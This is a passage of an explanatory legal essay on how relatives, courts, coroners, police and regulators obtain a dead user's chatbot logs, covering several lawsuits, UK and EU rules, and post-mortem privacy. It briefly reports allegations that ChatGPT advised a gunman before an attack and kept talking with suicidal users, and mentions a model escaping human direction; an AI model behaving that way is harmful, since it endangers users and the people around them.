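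All three arguments concerned other people's interests, but the people with the most direct stake either opposed OpenAI or stayed silent. Under Corley's reasoning, a company might do better if the police asked for secrecy or the dead user's relatives objected to publication.

She did allow two kinds of redaction that the plaintiffs had requested, one for practical guidance on making weapons and one for references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" were a central issue in the cases, so the public could not understand the dispute without them. This refusal is harder to accept than the rest of the ruling, since a summary might have explained the issue with less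 exposure. However, the user was dead, and the allegation was about those replies.

Published accounts differ on how much the order released. CP24 reported that the chats would become public on 8 December, except for the passages about weapons. Bot Mutiny describes a narrower release, in which the plaintiffs had to file their complaints and briefs publicly on 8 December, but the complete logs stayed sealed while the parties spent up to 14 days preparing another request. If this more detailed account is right, the first release consists only of passages that lawyers chose to quote.

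The difference matters because the two sides were already arguing over which chats were quoted. On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits and accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Without the full log, nobody outside the case can check those totals or find out what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time.

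News organisations can ask to join a case solely to have its files unsealed. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, tried this in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, but Corley denied the request as moot after deciding the sealing question herself. In the copyright litigation, Bloomberg Industry Group made a similar request in September 2026 to see the redacted parts of a proposed complaint. Microsoft objected but the publishers did not, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026). Reporters can't use this route to get a safety flag that the company has produced to the plaintiffs but nobody has filed with the court.

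### Twenty million conversations

The largest known order for chatbot logs came from the copyright case against OpenAI. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for a sample of 120 million logs from the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI offered 20 million and said it would remove personal information with its own software. The plaintiffs accepted but kept the right to ask for more.

In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million conversations for material related to the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matches. The plaintiffs asked for the whole sample the next day, and Judge Wang ordered it on 7 November. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reported that she reasoned even conversations with no trace of the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant, because OpenAI was arguing that its use of the articles was fair. Analyzing how people use ChatGPT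 requires the ordinary conversations too.

Wang treated users' privacy as a sincere interest to weigh against the value of the evidence. She found three protections sufficient:

- the sample was a tiny fraction of the stored logs
- OpenAI would remove identifying details
- a protective order already restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the evidence.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He was reviewing another judge's decision rather than deciding the question afresh, and he found it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein found that case different, partly because nobody disputed OpenAI's right to keep its chat logs. He also found no legal authority requiring a judge to choose the least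 burdensome form of discovery.

OpenAI's narrower proposal would have exposed fewer people's conversations, but it would have left the defendant in charge of the search, and the plaintiffs couldn't have checked what it missed. In July 2026 they gave another reason for distrust when they asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted logs and hidden for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's replies for the plaintiffs' work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

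Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, answered OpenAI's privacy objection more bluntly. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", he said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. That is a good argument for collecting less data, but it doesn't help a judge decide how to handle data that already exists. A family looking for a dead relative's chats may also be glad the company kept them.

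In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. She said in the short order that she would explain it more fully later. The period suggests that the plaintiffs wanted to know how the model behaved without the filter. The order is therefore a useful precedent for comparing a model's replies before and after an update, at least in a lawsuit.

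### Why one person's history is different

A random sample can show how often a chatbot does something, but it is very unlikely to show what happened to one person. If OpenAI stored 20 billion conversations, the lowest figure that "tens of billions" could mean, a sample of 20 million would contain one in every 1,000. A woman with 400 chats would probably have none in the sample, and any that did appear would be hard to recognise because names had been removed.

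The sample could still help the neighbour's husband prove that the company should have known about a dangerous pattern. If one conversation in 10,000 involved a user in serious danger, a sample of 20 million would include about 2,000 of them, enough to see whether the chatbot's replies usually made things better or worse.

The privacy test works differently for a named person's log because two of Wang's three protections don't help. Reducing the volume doesn't protect someone whose entire history the plaintiff needs, and neither does removing the name, because everyone in the case knows whose chats they are. That leaves only the protective order, so the husband can't simply argue that a court has already approved the disclosure of chatbot logs.

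However, he is asking for one account, which is far less work to produce than 20 million conversations and much more directly connected to his claim. He can also use Wang's reasoning against a company that offers only the passages matching a list of search terms. A search for his wife's name would miss a chat in which the killer called her "the woman next door".

The company's own defence may make the whole chat history relevant. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that a "full reading" of Adam's chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His family disputes that. A company that relies on the full history in its defence has little ground to object when the other side requests it.

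### What the company can ask the family for

When a family sues to see the log, the company can also use discovery to seek evidence from the family. A company accused of causing a death will want the dead person's medical and school records, phone, messages to friends, and conversations with any other chatbot. It can also question relatives under oath, and its lawyers will probably read much of the family's own correspondence.

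In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the Raine family for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial, and for videos, photographs and eulogies from the event. The family's lawyers called the request intentional harassment.

Some of these requests are legitimate. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and the chats alone aren't enough to test whether it did. Friends may know about earlier distress that he never mentioned to ChatGPT, or how the chatbot affected him. In California, relatives who sue for wrongful death can seek compensation for losing the person's love and companionship, so evidence about their relationship is relevant too. A eulogy might contain evidence on either subject. If the judge refused all such requests, OpenAI would have to defend itself using a record that the plaintiffs had largely chosen.

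That argument is much stronger for medical records than for a memorial guest list. Attending a memorial doesn't show that someone knew anything about Adam's health or his use of ChatGPT. OpenAI could ask the family to name the people who did know, which would produce fewer names and more useful witnesses. Many mourners would reasonably fear that attending could lead to a subpoena. Other bereaved families may decide not to sue if they expect a company to ask who attended the funeral.

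A judge can refuse or narrow a request that would cause unwarranted embarrassment or oppression. California's constitution also protects privacy, and the state's courts weigh a serious intrusion against the need for the evidence. To protect the privacy of millions of ChatGPT users, companies have asked judges to let them produce less, remove names and restrict who may read what they produce. The Raines' lawyers could ask for the same protections, for example by offering the written eulogies under a protective order and withholding the list of mourners.

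## How coroners, police and regulators obtain the record

Officials can demand a conversation log without suing anyone and at no cost to the family. But the official decides whether to demand it, what to ask for and who may read the records. The law also limits when each official can make a demand. Police, for example, need a suspected crime, and a suicide usually isn't one.

### Britain's scheme for the death of a child

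Schedule 5 to the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 lets coroners in England and Wales require people to produce documents relevant to an investigation. This power works well for a local school or hospital but much less well for a company in California. When the person who died was a child, coroners can get help from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

Section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since April 2024, lets Ofcom require information from online services to answer a coroner's formal notice. Investigators of children's deaths in Scotland and Northern Ireland can use it too. The information can include what the child saw, how the service came to show it, what the child did with it and what the child wrote. The wording suits chatbots, although Parliament was mainly thinking of social media. A chatbot's replies are content that the child encountered, and a question about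 "the role of algorithms" could cover the model version and system instructions. Ofcom can also make a company "obtain or generate information", so the company might have to write an explanation as well as hand over files. Ofcom's demands must be proportionate and can't cover legally privileged material.

In 2025 Parliament gave coroners a way to stop online services from deleting a dead child's data, after a campaign by Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools Sweeney died in 2022. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2025* brought it into force on 30 September 2025. A coroner writes to Ofcom with the child's name, date of birth, any known email addresses and the services that may be relevant. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) confirms that Ofcom must then send those services a data preservation notice. Unlike a family's preservation letter, the notice is binding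 even if the company expects no lawsuit.

The Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, explained the procedure for preserving a dead child's online data in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (2025). A company that receives a notice must act without delay and keep the child's data for a year from the date of the notice. The coroner can extend this by up to six months at a time, as often as necessary, but has to remember to do so. Durran wants coroners to ask families early about the child's internet use, and to send a request unless they can rule out that it is relevant. Parents don't have to be certain about the details they give.

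The main weakness is that Ofcom only has to notify the services the coroner names. If parents know about their daughter's Instagram account but not about the chatbot she used, nobody may tell the chatbot company to stop deleting her conversations. Parents should therefore tell the coroner about every chatbot they find on a child's phone or computer, even one that looks like a homework tool.

Parliament has since voted to make the first step compulsory. Under section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior coroner would have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning that the body of a child aged 5 to 17 is in the coroner's area. The duty would not apply if the death needs no investigation or the child's internet use is irrelevant to it. The section would also shorten the first preservation period in England and Wales to six months. By July 2026 the government had brought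 only a minor part of the section into force. Notifying Ofcom within five working days would save most chats that a child had recently deleted from ChatGPT, but it could come too late for temporary Gemini chats, which Google keeps for only 72 hours.

Preserving the log doesn't let the parents read it. The coroner has to send a separate notice to obtain it, then decides which documents to give the family and other "interested persons", and what to redact. Inquests are normally public, so reporters can hear any messages read aloud. The rest of the log usually stays in the coroner's file.

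### Which chatbots the scheme covers

Ofcom can use these powers only on services that the Online Safety Act regulates. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act covers a chatbot that lets users share content with one another, searches more than one website or database, or can produce pornography. It doesn't cover a chatbot that does none of these things and only talks to its user.

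ChatGPT can search the web, and Character.AI lets people share the characters they create, so the Act probably covers at least part of each service. But if ChatGPT never searched the web during a child's conversation, OpenAI might claim that the conversation was not part of a regulated search service. A coroner would answer that the child used one product, and that the company can't divide it up after a death. The coroner's view seems more sensible, but no court has settled the point.

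The government accepts that the present boundary makes little sense. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation, running from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, on bringing more chatbots under the Act. It gives the example that Ofcom could investigate the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had created, but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

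These proposals concern a company's duty to deal with illegal content, and the announcement doesn't mention coroners. Ministers will need to make sure the new rules also apply section 101 to the added chatbots. Otherwise Ofcom could fine a company over what its chatbot wrote to a child but might be unable to obtain the conversation for the child's inquest.

### A request to Google that produced nothing

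Leo Barber was 16 when he died in London in November 2023. He had used an online forum where people discuss suicide, and the coroner, Edmund Gritt, found that it had contributed to his death. The case is the clearest example so far of how a US company may respond to a section 101 request, although no chatbot was involved.

Gritt sent Ofcom a notice so that it would obtain evidence from Google about Leo's online activity. Google provided nothing (Gritt, 2025, *Leo Barber*). Google's position was that the US company holding the data, Google LLC, was outside the jurisdiction of England and Wales, and that US law prohibited it from complying. Gritt expressed no view on whether that was right. Police could examine Leo's activity only because his parents gave them what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without those, Gritt wrote, the investigation "would have been frustrated and incomplete".

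The US law in question is presumably the Stored Communications Act. Its exceptions for giving messages to a government cover US federal and state bodies, not Ofcom, so Google has a reasonable argument for withholding the contents of Leo's emails. Its argument for withholding the dates and times when he used his account is weaker, because the Act generally lets companies disclose non-content records to anyone other than a US government body.

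A chatbot company would have even more trouble with this argument. It would first have to show that the Act covers chatbots, which OpenAI failed to do in the Tumbler Ridge case. Parents who represent their child's estate could also offer consent, as the Ajemian family did, although a company might still refuse.

Preserving data does not disclose it, so the US Act gives companies no reason to resist a preservation notice. The early figures are consistent with that. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) reports 119 preservation requests from coroners between 30 September 2025 and 29 May 2026, and companies complied with every one. Ofcom seems to count each service separately, so the number of children is probably much smaller. Coroners made only 13 requests for the information itself in more than two years. Ofcom did not name the services, so it isn't publicly known whether any was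 a chatbot.

Ofcom also reported that services provided information "in full or in part" in response to all 13 requests. This is hard to reconcile with the Barber case, because South London, where Gritt sits, made one request in 2025, and Gritt says Google provided no material. Ofcom may have counted a letter explaining the refusal as a response. Families can't rely on the reported response rate as a sign that a US company will hand over a log.

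### Chatbot conversations at inquests

A coroner can sometimes get the chats from the dead person's phone, without asking the company. One example is the Bolton inquest into the death of Charlotte Leader, a 23-year-old whose body was found about a year after she died. Police had examined her phone. Her last recorded activity, on 30 July 2024, was a series of messages asking ChatGPT for help, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*. The messages helped to establish when she was last alive but not why she died, and the coroner recorded an open conclusion.

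In March 2026 another English coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, described reading a conversation in which a person who later died had asked ChatGPT about suicide. Wilkinson noted that the chatbot's replies seemed to express some worry about the questions, but that it had not ended the conversation. He was concerned about the impact of AI but felt unable to act because its scope was growing so quickly.

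He could still have sent a report to prevent future deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths, the coroner must report it to whoever may have the power to reduce that risk. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, the recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, and the Chief Coroner publishes most reports and replies. A coroner can't use such a report to order changes to a chatbot. But by sending one to OpenAI, he would have asked the company to explain, probably in public, what it intended to do about conversations like this one. AI's rapid spread seems a better reason to send a report than to hold back.

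Reading a phone is also a limited way to investigate. In 2026 Warby and Williams, in *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire*, considered Ellen Roome's application to reopen the inquest into the death of her son Jools. UK Inquest Law Blog's *The modern Inquest* reports that the officer in charge was not a specialist in digital evidence and looked only at what an ordinary user could open on Jools's devices, and that the police had a full download but did not make full use of it. An officer who searched a phone for chatbot conversations in this way would not see deleted chats, safety flags or reviewers' notes.

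Coroners have fewer options when an adult dies, because section 101 applies only to children's deaths. If the woman in the invented case had lived in Leeds, the coroner would have had only the ordinary power to demand documents, which has no force in California. Ofcom can write a report to help with an inquest into anyone's death, but by July 2026 it had not issued one.

In British Columbia, an inquest takes place in public before a jury, which can recommend changes but can't decide who is legally responsible. The coroner can summon witnesses and records, but would also need help from a US court to enforce a summons against OpenAI in San Francisco. For the Tumbler Ridge deaths, the California lawsuits may be more useful than a summons, because a coroner can read any part of the log that a judge makes public.

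In the United States, a coroner or medical examiner mainly determines the medical cause of a death and whether it was, for example, a homicide or a suicide. Many can issue subpoenas, but OpenAI requires a warrant for the conversation itself.

### What police can get

Detectives need probable cause for that warrant even when the killer is dead. In the invented case, the police could still obtain the woman's chats to establish what happened and whether anyone helped her, even though nobody will stand trial. A warrant can also cover deleted chats that the company still holds, which her brother can't demand as executor.

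When a teenager dies by suicide, the police may have no crime to investigate unless they suspect that someone encouraged or assisted the death. Without a suspected crime, they may have to rely on the teenager's own devices, as they mainly did after Jools Sweeney's death. A murder victim's family can therefore expect more help from detectives than the parents of a child who died by suicide, although those parents may have more questions about the chatbot.

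Emergency requests don't fill this gap, because they cover only dangers that still exist, such as a suspect at large. OpenAI also disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025. An officer who makes an emergency request should start preparing a warrant application at the same time.

A company can also approach the police itself, as OpenAI did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the banned account under its revised rules.

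Police outside the United States traditionally have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty. They ask their own government to contact the US Department of Justice, which then gets a warrant from a US judge. This often takes months, so someone needs to make sure the company preserves the log in the meantime.

The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, offers a faster route to countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. Their police can send an order from their own courts straight to a US company. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Britain's covers companies that process or store data for the public as well as those that carry messages, so it probably includes chatbot companies.

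But the agreement covers only serious crime, and British authorities can't use it to target people in the United States. Gritt couldn't have used it to investigate a suicide. British police could use it if they suspected that another person had encouraged the suicide, since that offence carries up to 14 years in prison. A coroner may therefore want to ask the police early on whether they are considering such a charge.

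Canada began negotiating its own agreement in 2022. Its courts have also tried to get records from US companies directly. In 2018 British Columbia's highest court held that a judge in the province could order Craigslist to produce a user's records, although the company had no office there. It is less clear what a Canadian judge can do if the company ignores the order.

Under European Union rules that have applied since August 2026, authorities in most member states can send an order directly to a company's representative in another member state. The representative has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. OpenAI's Irish company would be the likely recipient. It might object that the rules cover only services through which users communicate with each other, or services for which storing data is a defining feature. A chatbot isn't obviously either, so Europe may soon have a dispute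 similar to the one over the Stored Communications Act.

### The Florida State University case

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder. OpenAI says that after the attack it identified a ChatGPT account it believed was his and gave the information to the police.

The conversations were at first evidence about Ikner, but a year later they were also evidence about OpenAI. In April 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed the logs, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of the company. He alleged that ChatGPT had given the gunman significant advice before the attack, and said that if a person had written those replies, the state would be charging that person with murder. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT gave factual answers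 that anyone could have found in public sources, and did not encourage anything illegal.

Florida treats someone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. To convict a company on that basis, prosecutors would normally have to prove that it, or someone acting for it, intended to help. A chat log can show what advice a user received, but it is little evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew or intended. Uthmeier's office therefore subpoenaed other material, including the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others and on reporting possible crimes to the police. The families suing over Tumbler Ridge want much the same records.

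The log became public in an unusual way. Prosecutors got the conversations without the families having to sue OpenAI. Under Florida's strong public-records law, evidence that prosecutors have given to a defendant generally becomes public unless an exemption applies, so news organisations could report on the messages long before the murder case was over. If the gunman had died, there would have been no defendant, and the public would probably have seen much less.

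A criminal investigation can also make a company less willing to talk. Any employee who explains a decision about the account might help build a case against OpenAI, so lawyers will usually tell staff to say as little as possible.

### What regulators ask for

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, make money from users' attention and use what people tell the chatbots.

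The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A company has to reply, but it could answer every question in the order without handing over the conversations of any child who died. The FTC also has to protect trade secrets and usually publishes what it learns as a general report, which can take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the results in September 2024.

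State attorneys general tend to investigate particular companies. They can issue civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas but don't require a lawsuit. In August 2025, for example, Texas's attorney general sent them to Meta and Character.AI over claims that their chatbots were marketed as mental health tools. An attorney general could use such a demand to seek the log of someone who died, along with the flags and staff messages about it.

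If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, companies will insist on a warrant before handing over messages, and the FTC can't get one because it enforces only civil law. It might then be able to count a company's safety flags but not read the conversations that triggered them. It could still ask for the family's consent, or use a copy the family already had.

Families rarely learn what an investigation has found unless the agency sues or settles. The FTC's settlements often require a company to keep specified records for years and produce them on request, a requirement that no executor or coroner can impose. An attorney general who settled with a chatbot company could ask it to preserve the full record whenever it learned that a user had died.

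Attorneys general have also asked companies to report problems voluntarily. In December 2025 several dozen of them sent the leading AI companies a letter, which had no legal force, about replies that flatter users or encourage delusions. They wanted companies to handle harm to users' mental health as they handle security breaches, with a clear procedure for reporting it.

### Whether a company must report a death

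Several new laws require AI companies to report certain incidents. They were written mostly for very large disasters or faulty high-risk systems, so a death after months of private conversation with a chatbot does not fit them well. The table shows how each law would probably treat such a death.

| Law | Does one death linked to a chat count? | Deadline | Must the company keep or hand over the log? |
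|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but a general chatbot is not normally high-risk | 10 days | Keep automatic logs for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Probably, if the company suspects a causal link | 10 days under the code of practice | Keep incident records for five years under the code; no automatic duty to hand over the log |
| California SB 53 | Almost never | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No |
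| California SB 243 | No | Yearly reports from July 2027 | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost never | 72 hours | No |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or certain other harms. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must track these incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. These companies probably include the makers of the best-known chatbots.

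A company that signs the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, agrees to report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. The report should set out the chain of events and, as far as the company knows, the model's replies and the inputs that produced them. This comes close to describing the conversation log, but in the company's own words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

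The company is also the first to decide whether its model helped to cause the death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. If it took the same view of a death in Lyon, it might decide it had nothing to report. Under the code, companies should report a reasonable suspicion as well as an established link, so a detailed complaint from the parents should make it harder for the company to justify not reporting. Parents who suspect a link should therefore write to the company and send a copy to the AI Office, which can demand more information. The AI Office must keep the company's confidential information secret, and the parents have no right to see the report.

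California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. The main category is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve something like expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall below the casualty threshold.

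SB 53 also counts a death caused by "loss of control" of a model. The legislature seems to have meant a model that escapes human direction, and a company would be unlikely to report an ordinary conversation on this basis. A family's lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control if it encourages suicide against its developer's instructions. But even if the company filed a report, it would be exempt from California's public-records law.

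New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions but gives companies 72 hours to report, so they will report the same rare events faster.

SB 243, another California law, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. The reports must leave out anything that identifies a user, and they don't have to count deaths, so a company can comply without disclosing that a user it referred later died.

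## Protecting the privacy of the dead and of others in the record

An executor, plaintiff or coroner who obtains a conversation log may read things the user never told anyone. 9to5Mac's *DuckDuckGo survey highlights how much personal information users share with AI* reports that nearly one in three AI users had told a chatbot something they would not tell friends, family, colleagues or medical professionals. CyberInsider reports that 43% of parents with children at home had confided something they had never shared with a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child. DuckDuckGo, a search company, benefits from such results because it promotes its own AI service as more private than its rivals, but the results are plausible.

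### Whose privacy is at stake

The relatives who ask for a log are often the people the user was hiding things from. In the invented case, the brother might learn that his sister had an affair, or that she was afraid of him. Before appointing someone as executor, a court doesn't normally ask what the dead person said about them in private.

The chats also describe people who never used the chatbot. Someone who wants help with a letter to an ex-wife may type in her address, her illness and the name of the children's school. She probably doesn't know the log exists, so she can't object before a judge decides who may read it.

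Survivors can disagree about whether to publish a conversation log. A mother may want to publish her daughter's chats to warn other families, while the daughter's teenage son dreads his classmates reading them. US law gives some weight to the son's concern. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the Supreme Court recognised that close relatives have a privacy interest of their own, and let the government withhold photographs taken after the death of Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer.

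Living users may confide less if they expect somebody to open their chats one day. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, but that people's behaviour did not match their concerns. Many may not know the risk. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, only 25% of people realised that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. More may soon learn this from court cases. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on the "growing number of Americans" whose private chats have become public in court.

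There is some evidence from outside chatbots that people hold back when they fear being watched. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Those readers feared a government watching them while they were alive. A rule that opened logs only after a death, to a few people with a good reason, would presumably deter fewer users. But it might deter a teenager who is thinking about suicide and doesn't want his parents to know. He might stop confiding in the chatbot, or switch to temporary chats and leave less evidence.

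### Whether the dead can have privacy

The oldest argument against privacy after death comes from Epicurus, who held that death can't harm us because we stop existing when we die. On this view, the brother can't wrong his sister by reading her chats, and only the interests of living people count.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a betrayal can harm someone who never finds out about it. Joel Feinberg argued that some interests outlast the person who had them, so breaking a promise to a dead friend can still set back something the friend cared about. It remains unclear who suffers this harm. George Pitcher argued that it falls on the person as she was when alive, because what she wanted then will not happen.

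A more practical argument, which does not depend on any theory about the dead, is that people can speak more freely while they are alive if they trust others to keep their secrets. But that benefit depends on users knowing the rule, and most know little about what happens to their chats.

The usual legal definition of post-mortem privacy comes from the scholars Lilian Edwards and Edina Harbinja, who describe it as a person's right to control what becomes of their "reputation, dignity, integrity, secrets or memory after death". Van Kempen and colleagues explain that Harbinja bases this right on autonomy, so a person who may decide who gets her house should also have a say in who gets her secrets. In an interview for the University of Copenhagen, Harbinja acknowledged that legal theorists dispute the place of dignity in this definition, while secrets and reputation fit existing privacy law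 more easily.

4S's *Encountering the data lives of the dead* discusses a much stronger claim, that a person's data forms a digital self that survives death and may have rights. Researchers would then need consent to study it, as they do with living participants. This would rule out most investigations of a death, because the user can no longer consent. It seems more sensible to ask how the log will be used. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) points out that someone might accept relatives reading their diary but not an AI using it to write new statements in their name. A user might likewise accept investigators reading her chats after her death but object to a company training a model on them.

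US law protects some of a dead person's secrets. In general, nobody can sue for invading a dead person's privacy. But in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to give prosecutors the notes of a lawyer whom Foster had consulted shortly before he died. The Court reasoned that clients care what happens to their reputation, friends and family after their death, and would tell their lawyers less if the privilege ended with them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that a criminal case may sometimes need the evidence more than a dead client needs the secrecy. Medical privacy rules take another approach. They protect a patient's records for 50 years after death but generally let the personal representative see what the estate needs. (European data law mostly leaves the dead to each country's own rules.)

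The case for privacy is strongest for secrets that had nothing to do with the death. It is much weaker for what the woman in the invented case wrote about her neighbour. If interests can survive death, the neighbour's do too, and the neighbour would surely have wanted her husband to know why she died.

### What users want

Researchers have asked people what should happen to their personal data after they die, but apparently not about chatbot logs specifically. *Data After Death* (Reeves, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,020 Australians, most of whom wanted some control over how others manage and share their data. Van Kempen and colleagues describe two more surveys. Most of the 165 participants in Dublin in 2023 thought that data remains personal after death. Many of the 2,749 participants in Japan preferred deletion, and only about 20% would let a company use their data commercially,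 even if it paid them while they were alive.

Chen, Vitale and McGrenere (2021), in *What Happens After Death?*, showed possible planning tools to 20 people aged 18 to 81. The participants wanted individual control over how others would remember them and found the idea of a complete replica of their data creepy. A full chatbot history may come close to such a replica.

These results support giving users a choice, but they offer little guidance for cases where someone died without making one. A better survey would ask chatbot users separately about access by a spouse, a parent, a court and a safety investigator. It would also ask whether their answers change if the chatbot may have contributed to the death.

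### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats, Sam Altman suggested that society might need an "AI privilege", which would let users keep even relevant chats out of evidence. He wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". The next month he told the podcaster Theo Von that the lack of such protection was "screwed up", according to Creative Collaboration's *Health chatbots could pave the way for ‘AI privilege’ in court* (2026).

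Robbins argues in *Against an AI Privilege* that existing privileges protect human relationships in which the listener has an enforceable duty of confidentiality. A chatbot has no licence to lose, as a therapist does, and the company behind it can rewrite its terms. Robbins also compares chats to diaries, which can be just as intimate but have no privilege of their own. Robbins's most important objection in the case of a death is that a privilege would mainly shield the companies, since the chats may be the best evidence against them.

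A law could avoid part of that problem if it gave the privilege to the user, let the personal representative waive it, and barred the company from invoking it for its own benefit. This would help Soelberg's estate but not his mother's. The brother in the invented case, who has to protect the estate, would probably refuse to waive the privilege for the neighbour's husband.

Altman's comparison with doctors also implies a duty that a company might not want. In many US states, a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone has a duty to warn or protect that person. OpenAI would have difficulty explaining why it should get a therapist's confidentiality without that duty.

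Robbins instead wants legislatures to write confidentiality rules for sensitive uses such as crisis support, with short retention periods, limits on training and a narrow way for judges to allow disclosure. That is a better approach, but with short retention periods, the log could be deleted before a family knows to ask for it.

Courts have not adopted Altman's general privilege. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, federal judge Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents recording an executive's exchanges with Claude. Heppner, who was charged with fraud, had used Claude to work out a defence after learning that he was under investigation. Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy warned that the company might disclose chats to others. He also refused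 protection under the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

Some courts have been more protective of chats sought in litigation. In a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the chats of John Recchio, a self-represented defendant. Fischer (2026) cancelled the subpoena in *Assini v Hayward*, following a Colorado decision that using a chatbot does not end every expectation of privacy, even when the user knows that a company stores the conversation. A Texas court had protected another litigant's ChatGPT conversations the day before, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery*.

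These decisions protect preparation for a lawsuit, so they would rarely cover what someone told a chatbot before dying. They matter more to survivors. A widow who asks ChatGPT to help plan her case against OpenAI may create a log that the company can demand, so she should speak to her lawyer first.

### Ways to disclose less

A judge doesn't have to choose between releasing a whole log and withholding it. The table applies seven narrower methods to the invented case.

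| Method | What the reader receives | Evidence that could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Date range | Every chat between two dates | The effect of the model update, if the range covers only the final weeks |
| Search terms | Chats containing listed words | Nicknames, misspellings and images; replies urging her to get help |
| Private review by a judge | Passages the judge considers relevant | Remarks whose meaning only a relative or an expert would recognise |
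| Neutral reviewer | Passages that fit the reviewer's instructions | Anything important that nobody thought to include in the instructions |
| Redaction | The log with some passages hidden | The identity of a witness or of another person in danger |
| De-identification | The log without identifying details | Her age, exact dates and links to phone or police records |
| Supervised reading | The full text, but no copy | Patterns that only software would find |

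A date range is the simplest option and is hard to manipulate, because it includes the chatbot's good replies along with its bad ones. Search terms can distort the record, since a list of words about violence would find her worst messages but might miss an evening when the chatbot talked her out of something. The company could instead use an AI model to search by meaning, but someone outside the company would have to check what the model left out.

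Private review by a judge works well for a few disputed passages, but it would be impractical for the log in the Bowen Wan case, which has more than 270,000 messages. A judge who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 750 hours.

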